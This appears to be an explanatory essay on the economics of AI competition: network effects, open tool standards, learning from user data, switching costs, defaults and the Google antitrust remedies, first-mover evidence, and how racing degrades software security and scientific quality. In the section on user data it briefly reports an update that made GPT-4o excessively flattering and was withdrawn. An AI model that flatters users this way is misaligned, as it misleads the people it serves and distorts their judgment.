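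The argument about racing holds even if the best product wins, as long as the winner earns much more profit than everyone else. Puffert notes that Liebowitz and Margolis's categories leave out who wins and who loses. The subsidies they rely on to prevent bad outcomes could also make a race more intense. Arthur assumed that nobody owned or promoted the competing products, but companies own AI models and promote them heavily. A company that expects the market to tip has to win early users before its rivals do, whether or not its product is the best.

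### Applications for Windows and tools for AI

Katz and Shapiro also described indirect network effects, such as the one between computers and the programs written for them. Microsoft's Windows became the standard example. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge found in 1999 that Windows ran more than 70,000 applications. IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers to its own system, OS/2 Warp. At its peak, OS/2 Warp ran about 2,500 applications and had 10% of the market. IBM then concluded that it could not compete with Windows. Customers did not want a system with so few applications, and without more customers, programmers did not want to write for it.

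The judge also found that Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java language threatened Microsoft's position. Programmers who wrote for either could hope their programs would run on any operating system, and a rival to Windows would then have needed far fewer applications of its own. Microsoft's attempts to hold both back were central to the case.

The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside service that an assistant can use on a customer's behalf. In October 2025 OpenAI began letting other companies offer apps inside ChatGPT, so users can look for a house or make a playlist without leaving the conversation. If companies built such apps only for the most popular assistant, and users then chose the assistant with the most apps, the market could tip as the market for operating systems did.

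Open standards make this less likely. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. To connect five assistants to 100 tools, programmers can add support for the standard once to each assistant and each tool, 105 additions in all, instead of writing 500 separate connectors. A new assistant that supports the standard can use all 100 tools from its first day. OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025 and later built its ChatGPT apps on it. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to a new body under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

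Katz and Shapiro argue that firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility, so OpenAI's decision to support Anthropic's standard is surprising, given that ChatGPT had the most users. OpenAI may have had little to protect, because its earlier attempts to build a collection of add-ons for ChatGPT had produced nothing like the 70,000 applications that ran on Windows. It probably gained more from tools that already supported the standard than it lost by helping its rivals.

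A large assistant keeps some of its advantages under the standard. A hotel chain can connect the same booking tool to every assistant, but the company that runs each assistant decides which apps to list and which hotel to suggest first. That company can also add features that work only in its own product. If most travellers used one assistant, hotels would depend on it for bookings, much as many already depend on their position in Google's results.

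Agents that deal with other agents could also create a direct network effect, which today's assistants lack. If a company's purchasing agent could negotiate only with agents from the same developer, every supplier that joined would make that developer's agent more useful to buyers. In April 2025 Google released Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different developers communicate, and two months later it handed the standard to the Linux Foundation. If agents can negotiate through such standards, a small developer's customers can reach the same suppliers as a large developer's, as with email. By Katz and Shapiro's reasoning, the danger would come later, if one developer's agents became so common that it gained more by closing them off to other developers' agents.

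### Learning from users' data

Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage*, model data-enabled learning as a separate mechanism. In their model, two firms compete for a stream of customers. The value of each firm's product has a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of customers the firm has already served, until the firm has learned all it can from their data. Because every sale also brings in data, a firm may sell below cost now to have a better product later.

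Suppose a product gains one point of quality for every million customers, up to a maximum of 20 points. A leader that has served 20 million customers is ten points ahead of a rival that has served ten million. If the rival can stay in business until it has served another ten million, it draws level, however many more the leader has served in the meantime. The rival may catch up sooner if it can buy similar data or copy the improvements. The leader keeps its advantage for longer if there is much more to learn, or if data go out of date quickly and both firms have to keep learning.

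Hagiu and Wright also distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. When a dictation program learns from a million people's accents, it works better for newcomers too. A music service that learns one listener's taste improves only for that listener. Learning about one user may keep existing customers from leaving, but it gives new ones no reason to prefer the larger firm.

Economists have measured how much user data improves web search, where people's clicks show which results they found useful. In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2022) kept the algorithm of a small search engine, Cliqz, fixed and varied how much data from past searches it could use. With enough data, Cliqz's results were similar in quality to Google's, leaving aside personalized results. The overall difference in quality came from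 less popular queries, for which a small company has few past searches to learn from.

In *Complementarities in Learning from Data*, Schaefer and Sapi (2023) studied search records from Yahoo. They found that search results improved as Yahoo gathered more data on previous searches, and improved much faster when it also had more information about the people searching. This suggests that learning about individuals can strengthen learning across users. Their study is less conclusive than the Cliqz experiment because they observed an existing service and had to use statistics to separate the effect of data from other influences.

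Rare queries make up a large part of search. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, and cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases typed into Google or Bing. Of these, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. Bing can learn to answer a common question about as well as Google does, but for most of those phrases it had no clicks to learn from. A search engine may therefore benefit from having more users even when it gains little from more searches for the same words, because more users ask a greater variety of questions.

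### Does use improve AI models?

An AI company has more trouble learning from its users than a search engine does. A click on the third result is a fairly clear sign that it was better than the first two, but a person who stops replying to a chatbot may be satisfied or may have given up. Asoni and colleagues argue that because these exchanges are complex, it is hard to build a system that improves itself as efficiently as search did. They add that training models on text produced by earlier ones can magnify errors with each generation, a problem known as model collapse.

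Users' approval can also be a poor guide to quality. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that too much training on users' preferences can make a model worse. They think additional user data bring diminishing returns and, beyond some point, probably do harm.

Goldstein and Salib conclude that user data are irrelevant "to a first approximation", mainly because of how companies now improve their models. Until late 2024 progress came mostly from training on ever more text written by people. Since then it has come increasingly from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a hard problem, such as one in mathematics, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This requires many problems with checkable answers, and virtual environments in which to train models.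 A company's engineers can build both without any customers.

They allow for one possible exception. A model learning an electrician's job might have to watch through a camera and tell a person what to do. But they doubt that "user data" is the right name for this, since the company might have to pay the person for the lesson. A rival could also hire electricians to teach its own model.

Coding tools provide some evidence on the other side. In September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a code editor, said it trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit on programmers' decisions to accept or reject its suggestions. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day, and the company updated it several times a day. A new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Accepting a suggestion is about as clear a signal as clicking on a search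 result, so user data should be unusually valuable here. But the company reported these figures itself. They also compare one version with the next, so they do not show how much worse the model would have been with half as many users.

Anthropic also seems to expect some benefit from user data. In August 2025 it changed its terms so that it could train on the conversations and coding sessions of consumers who did not opt out, and keep those records for up to five years. The change did not cover business customers, and OpenAI also does not train on its business customers' data by default. These exclusions weaken any feedback loop, because a bank that spends millions on an AI model may contribute nothing to its training. The data that AI companies cannot use may also be the most informative, since businesses give agents long tasks with real consequences.

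Hagiu and Wright's two conditions have opposite implications for AI. Models probably still have a lot to learn from use, particularly as agents take on unfamiliar kinds of work. But rivals can often learn similar things elsewhere, by paying programmers and lawyers to produce examples, building their own practice environments, or using distillation to copy part of what a leading model has learned. A company might also gain a lasting lead by using its models to speed up its own research, but that would not depend on customers.

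Asoni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about competition as a whole. They find neither strong network effects nor strong data loops in generative AI. They also note that search and social media were free to users, so an entrant could not undercut them on price. AI answers cost money to produce, so most providers charge for their better models, and a newcomer can compete on price. The free version of ChatGPT is a partial exception, though every additional free user adds to OpenAI's computing bill. *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that most of the business leaders Asoni's team surveyed used several providers at once, which also makes tipping less likely.

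Some of the people who wrote *Contested Ground* disclose ties to the industry. Chiara Farronato joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research was done, and the other three have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on antitrust matters. The paper dates from June 2025, before Cursor published its results and before ChatGPT had apps from other companies. Asoni and colleagues warn that the market could change if AI products come to rely more on proprietary data to tailor their models, or become part of platforms that collect large amounts of user data.

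The search studies suggest that a data loop, if one develops, will matter most for unusual tasks. Engineers can build a practice environment for common office software but are less likely to build one for a small insurance company's payroll system. An agent that had already learned from thousands of mistakes in such systems could have an advantage that a rival would struggle to buy. The companies could test this as Klein and colleagues tested Cliqz, by training the same model on different amounts of user data and comparing its results on common and rare tasks.

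## Switching costs, defaults and using several products

A company can keep its customers even if its product doesn't improve as more people use it, because leaving would take time, cost money or mean losing data. In the 1980s the economist Paul Klemperer worked out that firms competing for such customers charge low prices at first to attract them, then raise prices once leaving has become hard.

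Suppose two companies sell equally good bookkeeping programs. Serving a customer costs either company $100 a year, and moving a shop's records from one program to the other costs the shop $60. In the second year, a rival cannot profitably charge less than $100, so the shop's supplier can charge almost $160 without losing the shop. In the first year, before the shop has any records to move, each company will charge as little as $40 to win its business, because it expects to recover the $60 loss in the second year. The shop pays $200 over the two years, the same as it would without switching costs, and neither company makes a profit.

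If only one company is selling in the first year, it doesn't need to offer the discount. It can charge $100 or more that year and still collect the extra $60 in the second. A company that arrives later with an equally good program has to undercut the first company's price by $60 to win the shop. Early customers are therefore worth competing for even if no shop cares which program other shops use.

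Switching costs don't always lead to tipping, though. A company usually has to charge old and new customers similar prices, so if it has a million tied customers, cutting its price from $160 to $100 would lose it $60 million a year from them. It may prefer to keep the price high and leave new customers to a smaller rival. Klemperer and Alan Beggs later found that market shares can even out over time for this reason, although customers pay more than they would if switching were free.

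AI companies may be in the first stage of this pattern. Narayanan and Kapur mention critics who expect demand to collapse once the companies stop selling subscriptions below cost. But a company might also sell below cost because it expects computing to get cheaper. If prices later rose and few customers left, that would be better evidence that Klemperer's account applies to AI.

### When a better model is not worth the move

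A customer who is thinking of switching has to guess how long the better product will stay ahead. Suppose an architect would have to spend $300 worth of time to move her work to another assistant, which is worth $50 a month more to her than the one she uses. If she expects her present supplier to catch up in two months, the better assistant would be worth only $100 more to her over that time, so she stays. If she expects the lead to last twelve months, it would be worth $600 more, so she moves. She would break even if the lead lasted six months.

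Rapid changes of leader can discourage switching. Suppose a user already uses assistant A, and A and B take turns in the lead every two months for two years, starting with A. B is then ahead for 12 of the 24 months.

| What the architect does | Extra value from the better model | Cost of moving or setting up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Moves each time the lead changes | $600 | $3,300 | –$2,700 |
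| Sets up B once and uses whichever is ahead | $600 | $300 | $300 |

Using both works best here because she pays the $300 only once. If she also pays $20 for B in each month when it leads, she is still $60 better off than with A alone. But the calculation changes if she has to keep two sets of files up to date, or if B requires a yearly contract.

These choices affect what a company gains from a short lead. It will win few of its rivals' customers if most of them use only one product and expect that product to catch up. People who already use several products will immediately give it more of their work, but will take that work elsewhere when another model moves ahead. New customers have no existing product to switch from, so they will tend to choose the model that is best at the time, and some will stay with it. In a fast-growing market, a two-month lead can therefore bring in customers who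 stay for years.

### People who use several assistants

Many enthusiasts use several assistants. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and Llama in late 2025. Of the 170 respondents included in this count, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the past six months and 52.9% had used at least three. Average satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek was between 3.78 and 3.80 out of 5.

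Someone who tried a second assistant once and gave it up would count as a user of two. The sample is also unusual. Awan and colleagues received 388 responses, mainly through Reddit groups about AI and through professional networks. Nearly 80% of the respondents who described their habits used AI chat daily or almost daily, and 28% were software developers. People like these enjoy trying new tools, learn them quickly, and have more to gain from a second assistant than someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

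Even among people who work in technology, using several assistants may be less common than the survey's 82.4% suggests. Awan and colleagues cite a Rethink Priorities survey of nearly 2,000 American technology workers from early 2025, in which 82% used ChatGPT, 29% Gemini and 16% Claude. Anyone who used at least two of these must have used Gemini or Claude, so at most 45% of respondents used more than one of the three. Some may have combined ChatGPT with a product outside the three, and habits may have changed during 2025, but the gap is large.

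Awan and colleagues call switching costs negligible because a user can open another browser tab. They did not measure those costs, and the answers to their question about prices suggest some attachment to ChatGPT. Of 69 people who paid for ChatGPT, 43.5% said they would keep their plan if the price rose by 25%, and only 20.3% said they would move to a competitor. The rest said they would choose a cheaper plan or stop using AI tools. The increase would be $5 a month on a $20 subscription, so a small switching cost or a mild preference for ChatGPT could explain why people would stay.

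People may also think better of a product if it was the first of its kind they used. Users whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while those who came to it after another assistant rated it 2.82. The difference could be due to habit, or to taste, since people who began elsewhere may have wanted something that ChatGPT did not offer.

Stored memory could make leaving harder. An assistant that has a record of a user's allergies, family and unfinished projects saves the user from explaining them again, and a long chat history may hold work the user wants to find later. In late 2025, memory seems to have been more a feature users wanted than one that kept them from switching. Long-term memory across conversations was the second most common request in the survey, after image and video generation.

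Users can also take some of the memory with them. They can ask the old assistant to list what it has stored about them and paste the list into a new one. Anthropic's import feature for Claude works this way. European data protection law gives people a right to a machine-readable copy of data they supplied, which should help with old chats. Reproducing the way an assistant has adapted to someone over hundreds of conversations is harder than moving a list of facts, and the new provider may be unable to use the old one's files as they are.

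Some people become attached to a particular model. Narayanan and Kapur give the example of users who campaigned under the slogan #Keep4o until OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. Such attachment does not always help the company, since those users objected to OpenAI's own newer model. When a developer replaces its models every few months, even customers who never change supplier have to adjust.

### Defaults on phones and browsers

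Many people use whatever product comes with their phone or browser instead of choosing one. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default search engine in browsers and on Android devices. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tested why defaults work in an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users, 96% of whom did most of their searches on Google.

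Allcott and colleagues asked one group to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users picked Bing, so the trouble of changing a setting had not kept the others on Google. They offered some participants in a second group $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% of the Google users offered the money switched. When those who had switched were later given a free choice, 33% kept Bing, and 66% of those who kept it said it was better than they had expected.

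Google users in a third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back afterward. Of the 81% who accepted, about two-thirds were using Bing a week later, and 46% after two months. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who stayed said they had forgotten or been too lazy to switch back.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that switching costs in desktop search are negligible but that 34% of users persistently ignore the choice. Defaults also keep people from learning what the alternative is like. In the model, Bing's share would rise from 11% to 24% if users had accurate beliefs, full attention and no switching costs. Google would still have most of the market because most people prefer it.

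The experiment covered only desktop browsers, and switching may be harder on phones. The participants were richer and better educated than American adults in general. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, so the team had past ties to both sides of the dispute.

People also have to use an AI assistant before they can judge it. If a phone opens one assistant at the press of a button, its owner may never learn that another would suit her better. The enthusiasts in Awan's survey had already tried several assistants, so a default would probably influence them less. For everyone else, a company that wins a default early could keep many users after the agreement ends, as Bing did after two days.

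### The Google remedies and AI assistants

Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google over its search monopoly in 2024. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. By then, chatbots had become possible rivals to search engines. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta explains that he included AI products in the remedies to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to them.

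The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) still lets Google pay to have its search engine or its Gemini assistant set as the default, but it limits such agreements to one year. Google cannot make its payments depend on a phone maker's refusal to carry a rival's AI product. Nor can it make its payment for a default in Apple's Siri voice assistant depend on also getting the default in Apple's Safari browser. Apple must also remain free to promote other companies' assistants.

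These limits apply only to AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. Mehta rejected a broader definition that would have covered AI features for other purposes in Google Photos, Gmail and Drive. The judgment may therefore do little to restrict an assistant that Google builds into its office software to draft letters or fill in spreadsheets.

Mehta refused to ban all payments for defaults, because he expected a ban to harm third parties. He also declined to require choice screens, which ask people to pick a search engine when they set up a browser. Allcott and colleagues estimate that choice screens in Google's Chrome browser would have raised Bing's share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on all browsers would have raised it by 39 points, but at a cost of $73 per user per year, since many people would have ended up with a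 search engine they liked much less. They suggest making the smaller engine the default at first and asking people to choose after they have tried it. In their model, this lowers Google's share by 15 points and leaves users about as well off as before.

The one-year limit lets other companies bid for the default position every year, though a default is just as strong while it lasts. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) singles out AI companies as likely to benefit. Google must also share some search data with qualified competitors, and Mehta names OpenAI among the companies that already compete with Google or intend to. Allcott and colleagues doubt that such data would change much. They estimate that Google's data would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they regard this part of their work as more speculative.

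Google appealed in May 2026, asking the court to overturn the whole ruling or, failing that, to deny AI companies access to the data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In July the Justice Department asked the appeals court to consider the payment ban that Mehta had rejected, according to Perlman's *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (2026). The court will hear arguments in January 2027, so the terms on which Google can pay to make Gemini a default could still change.

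A company can also reach phone users by supplying the model behind another company's assistant. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement for Apple to base its next generation of models, including those for Siri, on Gemini. iPhone owners would use Google's technology without choosing it, but Apple would keep the relationship with them and could replace Gemini later without asking them to do anything. Apple would bear the switching costs, and it has engineers to do the work and can bargain over the price.

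### Tools that companies build their work around

Narayanan and Kapur expect lock-in mainly among businesses. Routing tools let a program send its requests to any of several raw models, but a company that uses a finished product gradually builds up documents, saved instructions, tests and customised models around it. If rebuilding and retesting all of this with a new supplier took six months, the company would not switch to a rival that was two months ahead.

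AI companies do not yet hold most of the information that would make it hard for businesses to leave them. A firm's customer records and payroll usually sit in older systems run by companies such as Salesforce, Workday and SAP. Narayanan and Kapur think AI companies could make businesses depend on them by supplying the agents that work across these systems. But if open standards make those agents easy to replace, the advantage may go to the customers or to the specialists who connect the systems for them.

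Contracts tie customers to a supplier more visibly. A business may sign for several years, promise to spend a minimum amount or pay in advance for credits that it would lose by leaving. Experienced buyers can refuse such terms or insist on the right to take their data with them, and competition authorities can easily spot contracts that shut out rivals.

Bundling is harder for a small rival to counter. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Microsoft 365, and Google builds Gemini into Google Workspace. A firm that already pays for one of these office packages may feel that the assistant costs nothing extra, so its staff need a good reason to ask for another. OpenAI and Anthropic have no office package that is as widely used. Being early also matters less when products are bundled, since Microsoft and Google could release an assistant late and still reach their existing customers. A firm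 that depends on Copilot is tied to Microsoft, which can change the model that Copilot uses.

Staff habits also make it harder to leave a product. People learn which instructions work with a particular tool, and may lose practice at doing the task unaided. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur describe as perhaps the first product from a major AI company designed to work like a colleague. Such an agent could collect unwritten knowledge about how each team works. Narayanan and Kapur warn that if a firm cannot export this knowledge, it effectively cannot get rid of the agent.

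This is mostly a forecast based on older business software, and Narayanan and Kapur themselves say it is unclear how long several of these ties would last. Evidence from 2025 suggests that businesses could still switch providers. Awan and colleagues cite a survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, which found that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI among business customers and that most organisations used several models. But many businesses were buying AI for the first time at that point, so Anthropic could have overtaken OpenAI by winning new customers without taking many from it.

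If Narayanan and Kapur are right, AI companies have a strong reason to reach businesses before those businesses build their work around a competitor's agent. One way is to offer a more capable model, and a company might cut its testing short to release one sooner. It could also reach businesses without releasing a model early, by sending engineers to set up agents at their offices, as AI companies have begun to do, or by offering a large discount in the first year.

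## Being first in software markets, and what haste costs

Reaching customers first helps a company only if they stay when a better product appears. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed why they might or might not. The bank Julius Baer quotes the three sources of advantage the paper identified: technological leadership, pre-emption of assets and buyer switching costs. A software company can lead in technology because it started learning sooner than its rivals. It pre-empts an asset by taking something scarce first, such as a group of experienced engineers or the default position on a phone. Switching costs then keep its early customers from leaving, as with a shop and its bookkeeping program.

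Latecomers also have advantages. They can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and wait to see which technology works. A new technology may let them enter the market, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. Lieberman and Montgomery (1998), in *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages*, added that pioneers often acquire the wrong resources because the best opportunities are not yet clear.

In the late 1990s many internet companies acted on only the first half of this argument. Their strategy was to "get big fast", an early Amazon motto. They sold below cost and advertised heavily, expecting to keep their customers once prices rose. The online grocer Webvan ordered about $1 billion of warehouses before it knew whether its first one could make money, and went bankrupt in 2001. Size gave it little protection because groceries have almost no network effect, every delivery costs money, and a shopper can go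 back to the supermarket the next week.

Lieberman himself became arguably the loudest sceptic of first-mover advantage, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

### Pioneers that disappeared

Studies in the 1980s found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that these studies had counted the wrong firms. The main database covered only businesses that still existed, so it left out every pioneer that had failed. Managers also classified their own businesses, and 52% claimed to be pioneers, including some who competed directly with each other.

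Golder and Tellis looked for the first firm to sell in each of 50 product categories, using accounts written when the products were new. They took usable information from 450 articles and 125 books. For example, a magazine in 1967 called Howard Johnson's the pioneer in restaurant franchising, a description that most people would now apply to McDonald's.

In the 36 categories with enough information, 17 pioneers had stopped selling under their original brand, a failure rate of 47%. Pioneers had an average market share of 10% counting failures as zero, and 19% among survivors, so leaving out failures accounts for about half of the gap between 10% and 30%. Golder and Tellis think misidentified pioneers explain most of the rest. The "early leaders", the firms with the largest share when a category began to grow quickly, had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or five years in categories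 that began after the Second World War.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still leading the market | 11% | 53% |

The comparison is biased in favor of early leaders, because a firm counts as one only if it has already succeeded. A company deciding when to enter can choose to be first or to enter later, but it can't choose to be an early leader. Golder and Tellis do not report how the average later entrant did. If 20 firms enter a market, their average chance of leading it is 5%, so a pioneer's 11% chance would be more than twice the average.

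The failure rate may also overstate how badly pioneers did. In the Los Angeles Times (1996), a critic named Rooney called it too high because many start-ups are eventually sold at a profit. Golder and Tellis acknowledge that they measured market share, not profit, and that a pioneer can charge monopoly prices until a rival arrives. In the post-war categories, half of the pioneers led for at least five years. Golder and Tellis suggest that firms may rush to market because dominating it is so valuable that even a small chance of doing so justifies the risk.

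None of the categories studied is software. The closest is computers, where pioneers did badly. Remington Rand sold the first commercial mainframe in 1951, IBM entered in 1953, and by 1955 IBM dominated. Some of the other categories, such as shampoo and canned fruit, have weak network effects, so the results may understate the value of being early in software.

Rapid technical change works against pioneers. Pioneers in durable goods such as video recorders failed 67% of the time, compared with 28% in non-durable goods such as soap, and Golder and Tellis attribute the difference to faster technological change in durable goods. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* supports their explanation. Pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality than variety.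 Both conditions apply to AI models, at least among customers who pay for the most capable one.

### Search engines, social networks and browsers

In web search, a better product overtook an earlier one. AltaVista opened in 1995 and had millions of users before Google existed. Google gave better results by ranking pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, and people could try it in seconds without losing anything. Google began paying for default positions only after it had a product that people liked, so those deals helped it keep a lead it had gained through better results.

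An early leader should be harder to displace in social networks, because people who switch leave friends behind. Friendster attracted millions of users in 2003, but its pages became very slow as more people joined, and many moved to MySpace. Facebook opened at Harvard in 2004 and then added one university at a time. MySpace had far more users, but this gave it little protection, because students mainly wanted to reach their classmates and Facebook could offer a complete network on each campus while it was still tiny overall.

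The contest between Netscape and Microsoft shows how much distribution can matter. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) describes how Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994. Navigator was not the first browser, but unlike its predecessor Mosaic, it displayed a page's text while the pictures were still loading. Within four months, three-quarters of internet users had adopted it. In May 1995, Bill Gates warned Microsoft's managers about the internet in a memo, and the company set out to catch up.

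Microsoft included its browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no extra charge and restricted Netscape's distribution. It also gave Explorer away to users of rival operating systems. Microsoft could afford this because it made money from Windows, while Netscape had to recover its development costs from the browser. In November 1998 AOL agreed to buy Netscape. Chan and colleagues say that Explorer was still slightly inferior in 1996, when its share began to rise. Their source is a software company's blog, so the evidence that a worse browser won is weaker than the evidence about distribution.

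Explorer led for more than a decade, long enough for Microsoft to benefit greatly, before Google's Chrome overtook it in about 2012. Chan and colleagues credit Chrome's speed and its suitability for modern web applications. Google also promoted Chrome on its search page, an advantage that few newcomers have.

Chan and colleagues see a parallel between browser bundling and Google's response to ChatGPT, which was to build Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome. Bundling costs more with AI than with browsers because each free answer requires computing, so it favours companies with large profits from other products.

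### Why companies ship insecure software

A company that wants to release sooner has to leave something out, and it often leaves out security. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. If a market is likely to tip, a company that spends a month looking for flaws gives a rival that month to sign up users. Few buyers will pay more for the safer program, because it may look identical to one that a criminal could break into in an hour.

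The incentive is stronger for the maker of an operating system, because it also has to win over the programmers who write applications. Rules that stop a malicious program from reading someone's files also make legitimate programs harder to write. A company that leaves out such rules will probably attract more applications, which will attract users. Once the system dominates, programmers have to keep writing for it, so the company can add the rules and leave the extra work to them.

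Anderson and Tyler Moore later called it perfectly rational in many markets to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3", as quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). They wrote that programmers had better tools than ten years earlier and could have produced more secure software, but the economics of the industry gave them little reason to.

Microsoft's history fits this account. In the 1990s its Windows systems for home users let almost any program change almost any file. In January 2002, after worms had infected many customers' computers, Gates told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. Microsoft then stopped most work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws. By then it had held well over 90% of the market for years. The timing does not prove that Microsoft had planned to postpone security, since the internet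 had also made old weaknesses far more dangerous.

### Selling first and fixing later

Releasing a program with known bugs can also be good for customers, if they get it sooner and the maker repairs it. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company's choice between testing a program for longer, which delays every customer's use of it, and releasing it early and paying to develop patches. Developing a patch costs about the same whether a thousand people install it or a million, because a patch, like the program, is a non-rival good.

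Suppose a bug-free program is worth $130 to each customer if the company releases it now, or $100 if it releases it in six months. Each bug lowers that value by 50 cents. The program has 100 bugs now and would have 20 after six months of testing. For $1 million, the company can develop patches that remove 80% of the remaining bugs soon after release. It charges each customer what the program is worth to them, and copies cost nothing to make.

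| What the company does | Value per customer | Profit with 10,000 customers | Profit with 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases now, no patches | $80 | $0.8 million | $80 million |
| Releases now and patches | $120 | $0.2 million | $119 million |
| Tests for six months, no patches | $90 | $0.9 million | $90 million |
| Tests for six months and patches | $98 | –$0.02 million | $97 million |

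With 10,000 customers, the company does best to test first, because patches cost more than they add. With a million customers, it should release now and patch later. The break-even point is about 33,000 customers. A car maker would not get this benefit from size, because it has to repair every car separately. If a repair cost $35 per customer, releasing now would be worth $85 per customer and testing first would be worth $90, however many customers there were. *Sell First, Fix Later* draws the same contrast with physical goods, where market size does not affect the choice of quality.

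In Arora and colleagues' model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because it charges a high price and sells fewer copies, so it gains less from patching than society would. When two firms compete, the one whose product is worth more to customers always enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but it spends more on patches afterwards. Some of the speed that competition causes may therefore be good for society.

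That conclusion depends on patches arriving promptly and reaching users. In later work, Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) modelled how a company decides when to patch a security flaw it knows about, and concluded that it typically waits longer than is best for society. A public body can speed up the patch by setting a date on which it will publish the flaw. Without such pressure, the company may leave the repair until its next version.

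Many users also fail to install patches. August, Dao and Kim (2018), in *Market Segmentation and Software Security*, observe that patching has worked less well than people hoped, partly because users who can decline updates have little incentive to make good decisions about them. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Someone who ignores an update also puts other people at risk, because an infected computer can attack other computers.

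These models show when a company gains by hurrying, but not how much worse competition makes real software. That is hard to measure because companies rarely publish their internal bug records, and because popular programs attract both more competitors and more people looking for flaws. The evidence is weak even for the familiar claim that a bug costs more to fix the later it is found. *Diseased disciplines* argues that this claim rests on a misquoted chart.

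### Racing to publish protein structures

The best measurements of how racing affects quality come from biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who compete to be the first to work out and publish the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The scientists deposit their results in a public database with standard measures of how sharp and accurate each structure is, so Hill and Stein could compare the quality of the work without relying on anyone's opinion.

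They could also tell which teams were racing. Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, explains that scientists report when they take their samples to a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. Two teams that collected data on the same protein around the same time were probably competitors, even if neither knew it.

Hill and Stein expected the most important proteins to attract the most competition and the hastiest work. They measured importance by predicting, from facts already known, how often other scientists would cite each structure. Structures near the top of this scale were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom. Scientists completed the top structures more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop that large would move a typical structure from the middle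 of the quality range to about the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein adjusted for the size and complexity of proteins, since important ones might be harder to work on, but the result changed little. They also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many structures and who had less reason to care about publishing first. Quality fell much less with importance in these groups, which suggests that competition was the cause.

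Another of Hill and Stein's tests provides weaker evidence. Structures that turned out to be in a race were finished about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that actual races are a poor measure of pressure, because scientists rush when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. They then used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than those of other species. The extra competition was associated with work that was about two months faster and 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This test assumes that studying a human protein affects quality only through competition. If doctors' need for a result also made scientists hurry, the test would overstate the effect of rivals.

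Hill and Stein also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists. They asked some to imagine a project with less than a 10% chance of a competitor, and others the same project with more than a 90% chance. The first group said they would take 17 months to finish, and the second group said 11. The second group also planned fewer checks, but their quality control score was only 3.4% lower. They cut the most important checks, such as repeating the main experiment, by 5% to 10%. Scientists may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger. The results were similar among more than 8,000 researchers in a range of scientific fields.

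People can cut corners even in a market that isn't winner-take-all. In scientific races, the advantage of finishing first is fairly modest. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*, Hill and Stein found that the second team to finish is nearly 20% less likely to publish in a top journal and receives 21% fewer citations.

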